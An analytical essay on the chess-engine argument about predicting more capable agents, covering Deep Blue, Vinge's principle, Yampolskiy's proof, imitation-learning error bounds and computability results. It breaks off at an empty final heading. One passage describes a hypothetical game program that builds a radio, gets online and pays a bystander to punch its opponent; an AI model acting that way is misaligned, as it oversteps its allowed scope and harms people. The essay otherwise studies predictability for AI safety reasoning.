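# Can a weaker observer predict a more intelligent agent? The chess-engine argument and its limits

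## What is the chess-engine argument, and where does it come from?

The chess-engine argument is about how well anyone can predict the behaviour of an agent more capable than themselves. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a player, a program or a person. The usual example is Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. Its programmers wrote the procedure by which it chose its moves and knew it would try to win, but they could not predict its next move. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) apply the same reasoning to machines that might one day outdo people at most things. They argue that someone might be able to predict where such a machine's actions would lead, even though nobody could predict the exact actions.

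Deep Blue played two matches against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Kasparov won the first match, in 1996, by 4 to 2, but lost one game. No program had previously won a game against a reigning champion, according to a reader's correction on the *Deep Blue* page of Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch by 3.5 to 2.5. Kasparov resigned the sixth and last game after only 19 moves.

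*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 book chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why the programmers had little choice but to give up knowing the machine's moves in advance. Yudkowsky has done most to spread the argument. To know every move, the programmers would have had to enter one by hand for every position the machine might meet, and there are far too many positions. The chapter adds that a machine programmed only with its makers' opinions about good moves could play no better than they could, and none of them was a world champion. This second reason is slightly oversimplified, since people with weeks to study a position find better moves than they would during a game, but the practical conclusion holds. The team wrote a procedure for finding moves and could no longer predict how the machine would answer, for instance, a particular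 attack on its king.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. It tries moves, then replies, then replies to those replies. White has 20 legal moves at the start and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 positions after one move by each side. After two moves each, there are 197,281 possible sequences. No engine can follow every line to the end of the game, so it has to stop each line at some point and give the position there a number for how good it is.

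The evaluation supplies that number. When game-playing programs were new, the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a simple evaluation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). In the lowest type of machine, he wrote, the programmer attaches numerical weights to such things as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces, and the machine picks the move with the greatest total. Many current engines get the number from a neural network, a program whose settings come from training on examples, but they use it in much the same way.

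Suppose an engine playing White combines search and evaluation to choose between two moves, A and B, looking ahead only as far as Black's reply. It scores each resulting position in pawns, from White's side. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +3 and −5. After B, Black's two replies lead to +1 and 0. The engine assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so it values A at −5 and B at 0, and it plays B. A deeper search repeats this calculation from the end of every line back to the current position.

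Someone who overlooked the −5 reply would have expected A. A deeper search might show that White has a strong answer to that reply, which would make A the right move after all. An observer who searches less deeply than the engine, or scores positions less accurately, can therefore follow the method correctly and still predict the wrong move.

Trying to work out the engine's plan would not help much either. Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) pointed out that most programs don't carry a strategy from one move to the next, although some store parts of their earlier analysis to save work. These are forum comments, but they fit the procedure just described, in which the engine starts a new search for each new position.

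The observer has trouble predicting the engine's move because the calculation is too long, not because it involves chance. An engine that searches to a fixed depth on a single processor is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The position and the code determine its move even before the engine computes it. In practice, a time limit can cut the search off at slightly different points, and an engine that divides its search among many processors may vary from run to run, but these variations are incidental to the argument.

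One reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's steps with pencil and paper and so predict its moves exactly, though this would take an unfeasible amount of time. This is compatible with the page, which refers to predicting the moves without the aid of a machine. The argument must therefore be about what an observer can work out by their own means in the time available. Wiener had similarly allowed that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but warned that they might do so long after the machine had finished its task.

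### What "stronger" means in chess

Chess has a standard measure of ability, which makes it a convenient place to examine the argument. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the score to expect when they meet. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

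A player's expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a 200-point lead gives 0.76, a 400-point lead gives 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

The formula uses no knowledge of chess, so a person who does not know how a knight moves could look up two ratings and forecast the score of a long match rather well, without being able to predict the moves. But the forecast is confident only when the gap between the ratings is wide. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points out of 6 in 1997, or 0.58 per game, which is the expected score for a player rated about 58 points higher than the opponent. Its 2 out of 6 the year before corresponds to a deficit of about 120 points. Six games are too few to establish a player's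 rating, and IBM's team had a year to improve the machine between the matches. Still, these differences are small, and a sensible forecaster would not have bet much on either match.

That makes the most famous example of the argument a poor fit for its second half. Everyone could be sure that Deep Blue would try to win, but it lost to Kasparov in 1996. Arbital notes that programs have since become much stronger on much less computing power, so a weak player facing a modern program is a better example than Kasparov facing Deep Blue.

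### Two claims

The argument contains two claims that writers often treat as one. Here, the observer is whoever tries to predict the agent, and a weaker observer is one who is less able than the agent in the domain in question, regardless of their abilities in other domains.

The move claim is that a weaker observer cannot predict all of a stronger agent's exact actions.

The outcome claim is that a weaker observer can still predict the result to which those actions lead.

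The move claim rests on the copying argument. If you knew exactly where Deep Blue would play in every position, you could play those moves yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. Since you are not that strong, you cannot know all of its moves. The word "all" in the claim matters because the argument rules out only an observer who is always right. It does not establish how often an ordinary observer will be wrong, so a club player who correctly guesses half of an engine's moves is not a counterexample.

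To predict the outcome, an observer has to know the agent's goal and have grounds for thinking the agent can achieve it against whatever opposition it meets. In both 1996 and 1997, Deep Blue's programmers knew that its goal was to win, but they had weaker grounds for thinking it could beat Garry Kasparov.

One claim is that an engine's moves are hard to predict, and another is that its results are easy to predict. Neither implies the other. An observer with a copy of a deterministic engine can run it to find its reply to any position, yet may have no idea who will win when the engine plays an equally strong rival. A beginner watching the engine play another beginner cannot guess its next move but is quite certain it will win. A spectator at a game between two well-matched masters may be unable to predict either the moves or the result. Evidence for the first claim therefore does not support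 the second, and the two need separate tests.

### Where the idea comes from

People have observed that machines can surprise their programmers for nearly as long as computers have existed. Alan Turing reported in 1950 that computers took him by surprise all the time. Delacroix (2021) connects Turing's surprise with the machines' ability to fill the gaps in his incomplete or faulty calculations. A machine can surprise someone in this way without being the better player, because the person has not done the calculation.

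Wiener's 1960 article, adapted from a lecture in Chicago the previous December, came closer to the present argument because his example was a contest, though he did not use the copying argument. He was attacking the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. His counterexample was programs that learned checkers by adjusting the weights in their evaluation to fit the games they had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written it, using tactics that person might not have foreseen. At chess, the learning programs were still only fair amateurs. Later writers often quote Wiener on machines that develop "unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". The phrase comes from the summary line under the article's title, but it is a fair summary. Wiener worried about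 speed as much as skill, because people might understand what a machine was doing too late to stop it.

The novelist Vernor Vinge ran into this problem while writing fiction. He had published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about artificially heightened intelligence, and the natural sequel would have had the first amplified human as its hero. He never wrote it, and when he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out what such a character would think of next, an author would have to be as clever as the character. Vinge came to believe that the problem extended well beyond fiction. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligences exist, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. This is much stronger than the move claim and hard to reconcile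 with the outcome claim.

Yudkowsky made the two claims together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite a 2006 text of his for their remarks on Deep Blue, but the best-known versions are two blog posts from October 2008. In the first, *Expected Creative Surprises* (24 October), he described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Against a better chess player, he could not predict the next move, but he could predict that he would lose, and a surprising move made him more confident of it. To distinguish this from the unpredictability of dice, he imagined a player that draws its moves at random from the observer's own guesses about Kasparov's moves.

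In the second post, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), published a day later, Yudkowsky asks what it can mean for a poor player to believe that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". If he had to guess either man's next move, he could only pick the best move he could find, so his guesses for the two would be identical. His belief must therefore show in the odds he gives on the final result. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because he knows where the friend wants to go and trusts the friend to know the way.

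The names came later, on Arbital, probably around 2015. Vinge's principle is the move claim restricted to domains too complex for anyone to play perfectly. The restriction is needed because in a game like noughts and crosses, a weaker player can learn the best moves, and a stronger one can then no longer surprise them. Vingean uncertainty is the observer's resulting state of mind. As the observer grows more confident in an agent's ability, they become less sure of its next action and more sure of the result. On a related page, *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) added that such ignorance can be local. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

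Arbital also explains why AI safety researchers took up a point about chess. Suppose an AI system designs a more capable successor or rewrites its own code. If Vinge's principle is right, the system has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. It must rely on more general knowledge, such as what the successor aims at and how well it reasons. People who build a system more capable than themselves are in the same position.

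*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) contains the most ambitious form of the argument. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, recast the copying argument as a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. As evidence that the effect is already visible, he cited existing programs, including Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-playing system Watson. He wrote that their developers did not know which decision the program would make at each turn and could predict only that it would try to win, "and win it did", although Deep Blue won only the second match.

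## Does it follow that a weaker observer cannot predict a stronger player?

It follows only that a weaker observer will sometimes be wrong. Someone could foresee 39 of an engine's 40 moves in a game and still be a much weaker player, if their one wrong guess was a move that would lose the game.

### The argument step by step

Applied to a chess engine, the copying argument brings together four statements:

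1. In every position that arises in the engine's games, the observer can name the engine's move, by their own means and in the time allowed for a move.
2. Anyone who can name a move in that time can also play it.
3. Anyone who plays the engine's move in all those positions gets the engine's results.
4. The observer gets worse results than the engine against at least one opponent.

These statements cannot all be true. A weaker observer gets worse results by definition, and in chess the two statements about playing the engine's moves are hard to deny. The observer therefore cannot name the engine's move every time.

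In chess, anyone who can name a move can play it, because moving a piece takes no skill. But a tennis spectator may know that the champion is about to serve into the left corner and still be unable to hit that serve. The copying argument therefore applies when an agent's advantage lies in choosing what to do, but not when it comes from strength, reflexes or equipment.

The same moves bring the same results. Suppose the engine and the observer each play a game as White against the same opponent. If both make the same first move, the opponent faces the same position in both games and gives the same reply. (An opponent who varies their replies will vary them in the same proportions in both.) As long as the engine and the observer keep making the same moves, the games stay identical to the end. The position must include facts that the board does not show, such as whether a king has moved and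 so lost the right to castle.

The argument also requires the observer to predict moves in many games, not just one. If an engine is deterministic, even a beginner can memorise a game the engine lost, repeat the winner's moves and predict every reply. The beginner can no longer do this once the game departs from the memorised moves, so they could not use these predictions to match the engine's results against other opponents.

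### What Yampolskiy's proof establishes

In his proof, Yampolskiy supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

The conclusion depends on what counts as prediction. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict a system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", even when its final goals are known. Someone who is right 99 times out of 100 does not predict consistently in this sense, so the proof does not rule that person out. The subtitle of Yampolskiy's published version accordingly refers only to the impossibility of accurately predicting *all* actions of a smarter agent.

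The proof therefore shows that no weaker observer can predict every move, but a weaker observer can still predict some moves in chess. When a king is in check and has only one legal way out, a beginner who knows the rules can predict the strongest engine's move with certainty.

Yampolskiy concedes most of this. He writes that unpredictability does not make better-than-random statistical prediction impossible but only limits how well it can do, and he expects the limit to matter most for superintelligent systems in unfamiliar domains. He may be right, but his proof doesn't show this, because it doesn't establish how large the limit is or whether it depends on the domain being familiar.

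The copying argument doesn't stop an observer from giving sensible odds either. Forecasters are calibrated when events they give probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that a rational observer should be able to give calibrated probabilities for Deep Blue's next move. If there are 20 legal moves, the observer can do this trivially by giving each one 5%. An observer who knows that strong players nearly always recapture a lost queen can give much more informative odds and still be far weaker than the engine.

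Some writers claim much more. According to its abstract, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that an AI's actions become harder to predict as its intelligence increases, and impossible to predict once it is intelligent enough. If "impossible" means that the observer cannot get every action right, the copying argument already supports this for an agent only slightly stronger than the observer. If it means that the observer can predict hardly anything, the claim needs other support. The number of mistakes that the copying argument guarantees shows how far apart these two claims are.

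### How many moves must the observer get wrong?

Suppose the observer makes a single best guess for each of the engine's moves. The error rate, e, is the share of these guesses that are wrong, counted over positions from the engine's own games. Let T be the average number of moves the engine makes in a game.

Now let the observer play their own guesses against one of the engine's opponents. Write S for the engine's expected score per game against that opponent and S′ for the score the guesses would earn. The observer's game matches the engine's until the first wrong guess. If there is no wrong guess, the two games are identical and so are the scores. If there is one, the scores can differ by at most 1, the difference between a win and a loss. So

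S − S′ ≤ the probability that a game contains at least one wrong guess.

An average game contains T × e wrong guesses. The probability of at least one cannot be greater than this average, because every game with a wrong guess adds at least one to the count. Therefore

S − S′ ≤ T × e, which means that e ≥ (S − S′)/T.

An observer who scores 0.9 less than the engine over games of 40 moves must have an error rate of at least 0.9/40, or 2.25%. The observer could still predict up to 97.75% of the moves correctly.

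A set of ten games shows that this can happen. The engine plays 40 moves in each game and wins them all. The observer guesses 391 of the 400 moves correctly but makes one wrong guess in each of nine games, and each wrong guess is a losing blunder. An observer who played these guesses would win one game and lose nine. The observer would therefore score 0.9 points per game less than the engine, with an error rate of exactly 2.25% (nine of 400 moves). No better guarantee is possible without a further assumption.

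One such assumption is that every guess is equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. A difference of 0.9 requires nine games in ten to contain at least one error, which under this assumption means an error rate of about 5.6%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult positions, so the higher figure is only a rough guide.

The calculation compares the engine with someone who plays the observer's guesses, so it also needs a link between those guesses and how well the observer normally plays. If the guesses would score better than the observer's usual moves, the observer could start playing them and would be a stronger player than their results had suggested. For an observer who already plays as well as they can, the guesses score no better than their usual moves, so the bound applies to the difference in actual strength. In the example from *Belief in Intelligence*, the guess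 and the usual move are the same, because Yudkowsky's guess at Kasparov's move is the best move he can find himself.

We can use the Elo formula to calculate the bound for players of different strengths. The bound holds for any opponent, so it is most informative for the opponent against whom the engine's and the observer's scores differ most. Under the Elo formula, that opponent is rated halfway between the engine and the observer.

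| Engine's rating lead over the observer | Engine's expected score against the halfway opponent | Observer's expected score against the same opponent | Guaranteed error rate over 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.70% |
| 400 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.30% |
| 800 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.05% |
| 1,600 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45% |

The guaranteed error rate rises with the engine's lead, but it levels off quickly. Two scores can't differ by more than 1, so over 40 moves the guaranteed rate can't exceed 1/40, or 2.5%, however strong the engine becomes. The copying argument therefore does not support Yampolskiy's suggestion that the amount of surprise can be estimated as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the agent and the observer. A lead of 1,600 points is eight times a lead of 200, but it guarantees only three and a half times as many errors, and doubling the 1,600-point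 lead would add almost none.

The guarantee is so small because a game of chess spreads the difference in skill over many moves. It is much larger when a single decision settles the result. Suppose each puzzle in a set has one winning move, and a player scores 1 for finding it and 0 otherwise, so T is 1. If the engine solves 99% of the puzzles and the observer solves 30%, the observer must mispredict the engine on at least 69% of them. The copying argument is therefore most useful for showing that an agent is hard to predict when it is applied to decisions of this kind.

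All of these figures are minimums. The real error rate could be far higher, and only measurement can show what it is.

### The same bound in imitation learning

Machine learning researchers have studied this relationship in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded examples. They start from how often the program's actions differ from the expert's, which they can measure, and try to work out how much worse the program might perform.

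Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the copy's errors can compound, and that the possible loss grows with the square of the length of the task. The exact result appears again in a paper that followed soon afterwards, by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They consider a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If ε is the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert meets, then

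copy's expected total cost ≤ expert's expected total cost + T²ε.

The bound for chess has T where the theorem has T² because a game is scored only once. In both cases, the chance that the copy ever departs from the expert's path is at most Tε. In the theorem, a copy that departs early can lose the maximum of 1 at nearly every step, for a total of up to T, so the bound is Tε times T, or T²ε. A chess game has a single score between 0 and 1, so a departure can lose at most 1 and the bound stays at Tε. The chess argument adapts the published result to this scoring and applies it in reverse, starting from a known difference in performance and working out how many errors it implies.

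Ross and colleagues also report that the bound is tight, meaning that some tasks produce losses of this size. In one of their examples, the copy's expected cost is (1 − εT) times the expert's cost, plus T²ε. Such a copy does as well as the expert in most runs but incurs the maximum cost at every step in a share εT of them. The ten games above have the same structure, with nine complete failures and one perfect imitation.

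Another of their examples, taken from Kääriäinen (2006), shows how quickly errors can compound. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the item before it. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to use its own previous prediction, which may be wrong. With an error rate of 2.25% and a sequence of 40 items, the program would make 0.9 mistakes on average if it always saw the correct previous item. When it uses its own predictions instead, their formula gives about 11.

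Suppose a chess engine is about to sacrifice a knight and follow up with a quiet move that makes the sacrifice work. An observer who foresees the sacrifice but not the quiet move predicts the engine better than one who foresees neither, but would just lose a knight by playing those guesses. A high success rate at predicting the engine's moves is therefore poor evidence that someone who played the guesses would play well.

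A second theorem in the same paper shows when the guarantee can be much larger. It counts errors over the positions that the copy itself reaches. The difference in expected score is then at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one departure from the expert's choice can lower the expected score if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In chess a single blunder can turn a win into a loss, so in general u is 1 and the result is the same as before. But if an observer's wrong guesses never lower its expected score by more than 0.1, it must disagree with the engine in at least 0.9/(0.1 × 40), or 22.5%, of the positions to end up 0.9 behind over 40 moves.

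The guaranteed error rate depends on how the weaker player loses. Someone who loses through one terrible move per game may agree with the engine on every other move, while someone who falls behind gradually has to disagree with it often. The copying argument on its own uses only the final scores, which are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

To reduce compounding errors, Ross and colleagues let the copy act, recorded the situations it got into, asked the expert what to do in them, and added the answers to the training data. An observer could do the same with an engine by asking it about the positions their own guesses lead to. This would probably improve the guesses, but the observer would then be getting help from the engine.

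### Calculating by hand and running a copy

The Arbital reader who suggested working through Deep Blue's calculation on paper also thought that if a person can do slowly whatever the machine does quickly, the machine might be faster at chess without being better at it. The reader agreed that Deep Blue would not count as more intelligent than people if the definition of ability ignored speed, but thought that under a definition that did make it more intelligent, the principle would fail unless there were time limits.

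The argument goes wrong only if the observer gets more time to predict a move than to play one. Suppose an engine examines 100 million positions before it moves, and a person needs one minute to work through each of them. Predicting one move would take the person about 190 years. Someone with 190 years for every move could also play the engine's moves, so they would not be the weaker player. With three minutes per move, they could neither predict the engine reliably nor play as well as it does.

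A commentator who spends a whole day on one position may predict the champion's move better than their tournament rating would suggest. The relevant measure of that commentator's strength is how well they would play with a day for each move.

Computers make the objection more practical, since programmers with a second copy of a deterministic engine can predict its moves perfectly even if none of them plays chess well. As the copying argument implies, these programmers could also play as well as the engine in a tournament by using the copy's moves. Without the copy, they cannot predict all of the engine's moves. Arbital distinguishes the two situations by restricting its claim to prediction without machine aid.

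The same reply applies to any other tool. If someone found a small program that needed little compute and always predicted a large engine's moves, that program would itself be an equally strong engine. An observer's strength has to include whatever they are allowed to use to make predictions.

This makes the move claim less of an obstacle than it sounds, because developers can still find out what a program will do by running it first. They need the same program, position and settings, and comparable hardware if the engine stops searching when its time runs out. They also need to start early enough, since a copy that starts at the same moment as the original, on the same kind of machine, won't finish any sooner. Whether a quicker calculation could always replace the full run is a question for the theory of computation.

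### Recognising a good move

Recognizing a good move is usually easier than finding it. Many club players can follow a grandmaster's combination in a book, although they would never have thought of it during a game. This might suggest that an observer could predict a strong player by recognizing good moves, without having the skill to find them unaided.

In chess, though, an observer can list all the legal moves. Anyone who could reliably recognise the engine's choice on seeing it could check each move and play the right one. With 30 legal moves and ten seconds for each, this would take five minutes. Given enough time, the observer would therefore play as well as the engine, so a weaker player cannot reliably recognise the engine's choices.

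Club players can understand a move after somebody has pointed it out, often with the moves that follow, but this is easier than predicting the move because they have already been given a large part of the answer. A quiz that offers two moves and asks which one the engine played also gives away much of the answer. It rules out every other move, so tossing a coin would be right half the time. A score on such a quiz cannot serve as the error rate in the bound, which requires the observer to choose among all the legal moves.

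Outside chess there may be too many options to list, and recognising a good one can then be far easier than finding it. A mathematician may check a long proof in an afternoon but have had no chance of discovering it. This is compatible with the move claim, because the mathematician could not have predicted the steps of the proof but can still judge them afterwards.

Sometimes even that is not possible. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases in which an agent relies on facts the observer doesn't know, so the observer would not recognise its strategy as a good one in advance. His example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person might understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. Whether such cases exist depends on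 how much there is still to discover in the domain. The copying argument does not show that they exist, since it concerns only whether the observer can name the action beforehand.

### Stronger at what?

Arbital describes the agent as smarter than the observer "in a domain". The argument needs this qualification, but Yampolskiy omits it from his proof. The contradiction arises only for decisions in which the superintelligence has an advantage. At noughts and crosses, it has none over a person who knows the best moves. If that person predicted all its moves, they would play as well as it does, which they already do. There is no contradiction, so the argument does not prove that the moves are unpredictable. They may still be hard to guess when several moves keep the draw, but not because of superior ability.

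One can repair the argument by restricting it to domains where the superintelligence makes better decisions than anyone else. This would exclude little if the system were superior to people at nearly everything. But the system's general superiority would not be enough to show that a particular action is unpredictable.

It can also be hard to say where a domain ends. Yudkowsky imagines a program that plays noughts and crosses but can also manipulate its own circuits to make a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. An observer who knew all about noughts and crosses would not be an expert in this program's domain, because its options go beyond the nine squares. The example is deliberately far-fetched, but it shows that the condition requires comparing the observer with the agent over everything the agent can do.

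### Unpredictable agents that are not stronger

The copying argument implies that a weaker observer will mispredict some of a stronger agent's moves, but an observer who mispredicts an agent's moves cannot conclude that the agent is stronger.

A grandmaster watching a beginner will often guess the next move wrong. Many positions have only two or three good moves and two dozen bad ones, and there may be no way to tell which of the bad ones the beginner will choose. A player who picked moves at random would be even harder to predict. Two equally strong players may also choose different moves when a position offers several good ones, with no effect on either player's results. All of this is consistent with the bound, which sets a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. When the two players' scores are equal, the minimum is zero.

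Yudkowsky describes a version of this in AI. A program may search options that people find hard to think about and produce strategies they did not foresee, while being less competent than they are overall. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be seen this way.

Yampolskiy quotes this passage, but he also cites two surveys for concrete examples of unanticipated actions by intelligent agents. One covers programs that evolve solutions by trial and selection, and the other covers AI systems built for narrow tasks. If Yudkowsky is right about most such cases, they are good evidence that programmers often fail to foresee what their programs will do, but weak evidence for the copying argument, which applies only where the program is better than the programmer at the task. A surprised programmer still has to check how well the program performed to find out whether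 it outdid them.

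## Do theorems about computation make the claim rigorous?

Besides the copying argument, Yampolskiy relies on two results about computation, Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, which he cites before his proof as strongly related to the unpredictability of AI. Several other results seem to support the same conclusion, but none of these results, including the two he cites, establishes the move claim. Some would hold even if the agent were far less able than the observer, and the rest compare the agent and the observer on something other than skill.

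### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide whether programs have a given non-trivial property. Such a method would take the text of any program and always stop with the right answer. The property must depend only on the program's outputs, not on how its code is written, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

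Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it will open a chess game by advancing the king's pawn. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q and, once Q stops, advances the king's pawn. The new program makes that move if and only if Q stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

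The theorem rules out a single method that predicts every program, but it doesn't rule out predicting a particular program. If a program always picks the first legal move in alphabetical order, anyone who reads its code can predict its moves. The difficulty in the proof also doesn't arise for a chess engine with a time limit, because the engine always stops. An observer can find its move in a given position by running it.

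Yampolskiy also quotes the researchers Rahwan and Cebrian, who write that Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. This is too strong for particular programs, since a programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move without running it. It also overstates what running a program can show, since a program that has not stopped after a year may stop the next day or never.

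Nor does Rice's theorem depend on the observer being weak. A superintelligence that worked by computation could not build the general checker either.

### Computational irreducibility

Predicting an engine by running a copy of it takes as long as the engine does, and for many processes there may be no faster way. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting it takes almost as many computational steps as the process itself.

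Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and all the cells update at the same time. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns one of two colours to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. He numbered them from 0 to 255.

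Some cellular automata can be predicted in far fewer steps than it takes to run them. Wolfram gives repetitive and nested patterns for which a different calculation finds the colour of a cell after a million steps in only 20, by working through the 20 binary digits of one million. He believes that most systems with complicated behaviour have no such shortcut. One can always write a rule that carries out several steps at once, but he points out that such a rule is more complicated and may save no work.

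Wolfram argues that a predictor must work out a system's behaviour faster than the system itself does, and so must perform more sophisticated computations. But he also holds that almost all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are exactly equal in the sophistication of their computations. If so, no predictor can be more sophisticated than these systems, as prediction would require. The claim of equality is a hypothesis, not a theorem, and Wolfram is careful about individual cases, describing the behaviour in one of his examples only as something that "appears to be" irreducible.

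Even if the hypothesis is true, it lends little support to the move claim. Under the hypothesis, systems are hard to predict because the observer and the system are equals, whereas the move claim is about a weaker observer. The system doesn't need any skill to be hard to predict, since Wolfram shows that quite simple rules can make a row of cells behave in a way that seems to follow no rule. Irreducibility also limits only how many steps an observer can skip, so someone with a faster computer can carry out every step and still finish before the system does.

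A chess engine's calculation may not be irreducible. In the earlier example, an engine chose between moves A and B by scoring four positions. Suppose it examines B first and finds that B is worth 0. Once it scores the reply to A that leads to −5, it can reject A without scoring the other reply. It picks the same move after scoring three positions instead of four. Real engines save an enormous amount of work this way, and nobody has proved that the remaining work can't be shortened further.

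### Predicting an irreducible process in outline

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether an observer could discard some of the detail of a cellular automaton and follow the rest with a simpler rule. This is called coarse-graining, and their method has four steps:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
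2. Run the original rule for N steps on every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, and note what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a table that replaces each block with a symbol, giving the same symbol to several different blocks.
4. Check that the middle block's next symbol depends only on the three current symbols, and not on the discarded detail. If it does depend on the detail, try another table or another N.

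When the check succeeds, the symbols follow a rule of their own. If a is the row of cells, f the original rule, P the replacement of blocks by symbols and g the new rule, then

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)).

Running the original rule for N steps and then discarding the detail gives the same result as discarding the detail first and running the new rule once.

Rule 146, whose patterns look random, shows how this works. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Under this rule, three adjacent black cells can come only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. Those five need seven the step before, and the seven need nine. If we group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all its cells are black, then after three steps a block is black only if it and both neighbouring blocks were black at the start.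 The blocks therefore follow rule 128, under which black regions shrink from both ends. An observer who sees 21 black blocks in a row, with a white block at each end, knows that one will be left after 30 steps and none after 33, even without knowing what the individual cells elsewhere will do.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They don't know whether the other 16, including rule 30, can't be coarse-grained by their method or just need more computing power. A successful coarse-graining does not always help with prediction, since the new rule can be as complicated as the old one.

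Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, so it may not be. Of the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof only for rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. They found that rule 110 also has a predictable feature, though a slight one. The pattern white, black, white, black, white can appear only in the starting row. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they concede that this example may look trivial and offer a better one, a 14-colour automaton that can also carry out any computation. Its designers had left part of its rule open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a suitable way, a four-symbol version of the automaton never changed, and this version correctly tracked three kinds of lasting structure in the original.

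An irreducible process can therefore have predictable features, and Yampolskiy acknowledges this by citing the finding. But the feature an observer cares about may not be one of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld could choose only among the tables that passed the check. Nobody has carried out a similar check to show that an observer could follow a chess game in outline and determine the winner.

### More time and larger boards

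Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time, a result known as the time hierarchy theorem. For example, if n is the length of the input, a program can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no program can solve in n² steps.

The proof uses a contrarian program. Given the text of another program, it runs that program on that same text for as long as the shorter limit allows, then gives the opposite answer. Technical details aside, every program that keeps to the shorter limit therefore gives a different answer from the contrarian when the input is that program's own text. The contrarian needs the longer limit because it has to run the other program and also keep track of the time.

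If the faster program is the observer and the contrarian is the agent, the theorem resembles the move claim, since an observer with less time fails to predict an agent with more. But the contrarian is designed only to defy the prediction, whereas a chess engine is designed to win and will play the move the observer expects if that move is best. The theorem shows only that the observer fails to predict some agents with more time. An engine that spent its extra time counting to a billion and then played the first legal move on its list would still be predictable.

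Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein (1981) applied this theory to chess on n-by-n boards, with one king on each side and more of the other pieces as the board grows. They proved that deciding who wins from a given position, with perfect play on both sides, is EXPTIME-complete. That is, a program can solve the problem in exponential time, and every other problem solvable in exponential time can be translated efficiently into a chess position on such a board. By the time hierarchy theorem, some of those problems take longer than any fixed power of n, so no program can solve n-by-n chess in time bounded by a fixed power of n.

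Both theorems describe how the work grows as n increases without limit, so they imply nothing about the ordinary board, where n is always 8. An 8-by-8 board has a finite number of positions, so a table could in principle list the best move in each, and a player with the table would only need to look up the answer. The table would be far too large to build, but that does not follow from the theorems.

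On larger boards, the result limits the engine as much as the observer. An engine with one minute per move on a 100-by-100 board would not play perfectly, and someone with a copy of it could predict its move in one minute. The result does support the condition attached to Vinge's principle, since it shows that sufficiently large boards are too complex for perfect play.

### Can a simple predictor learn everything?

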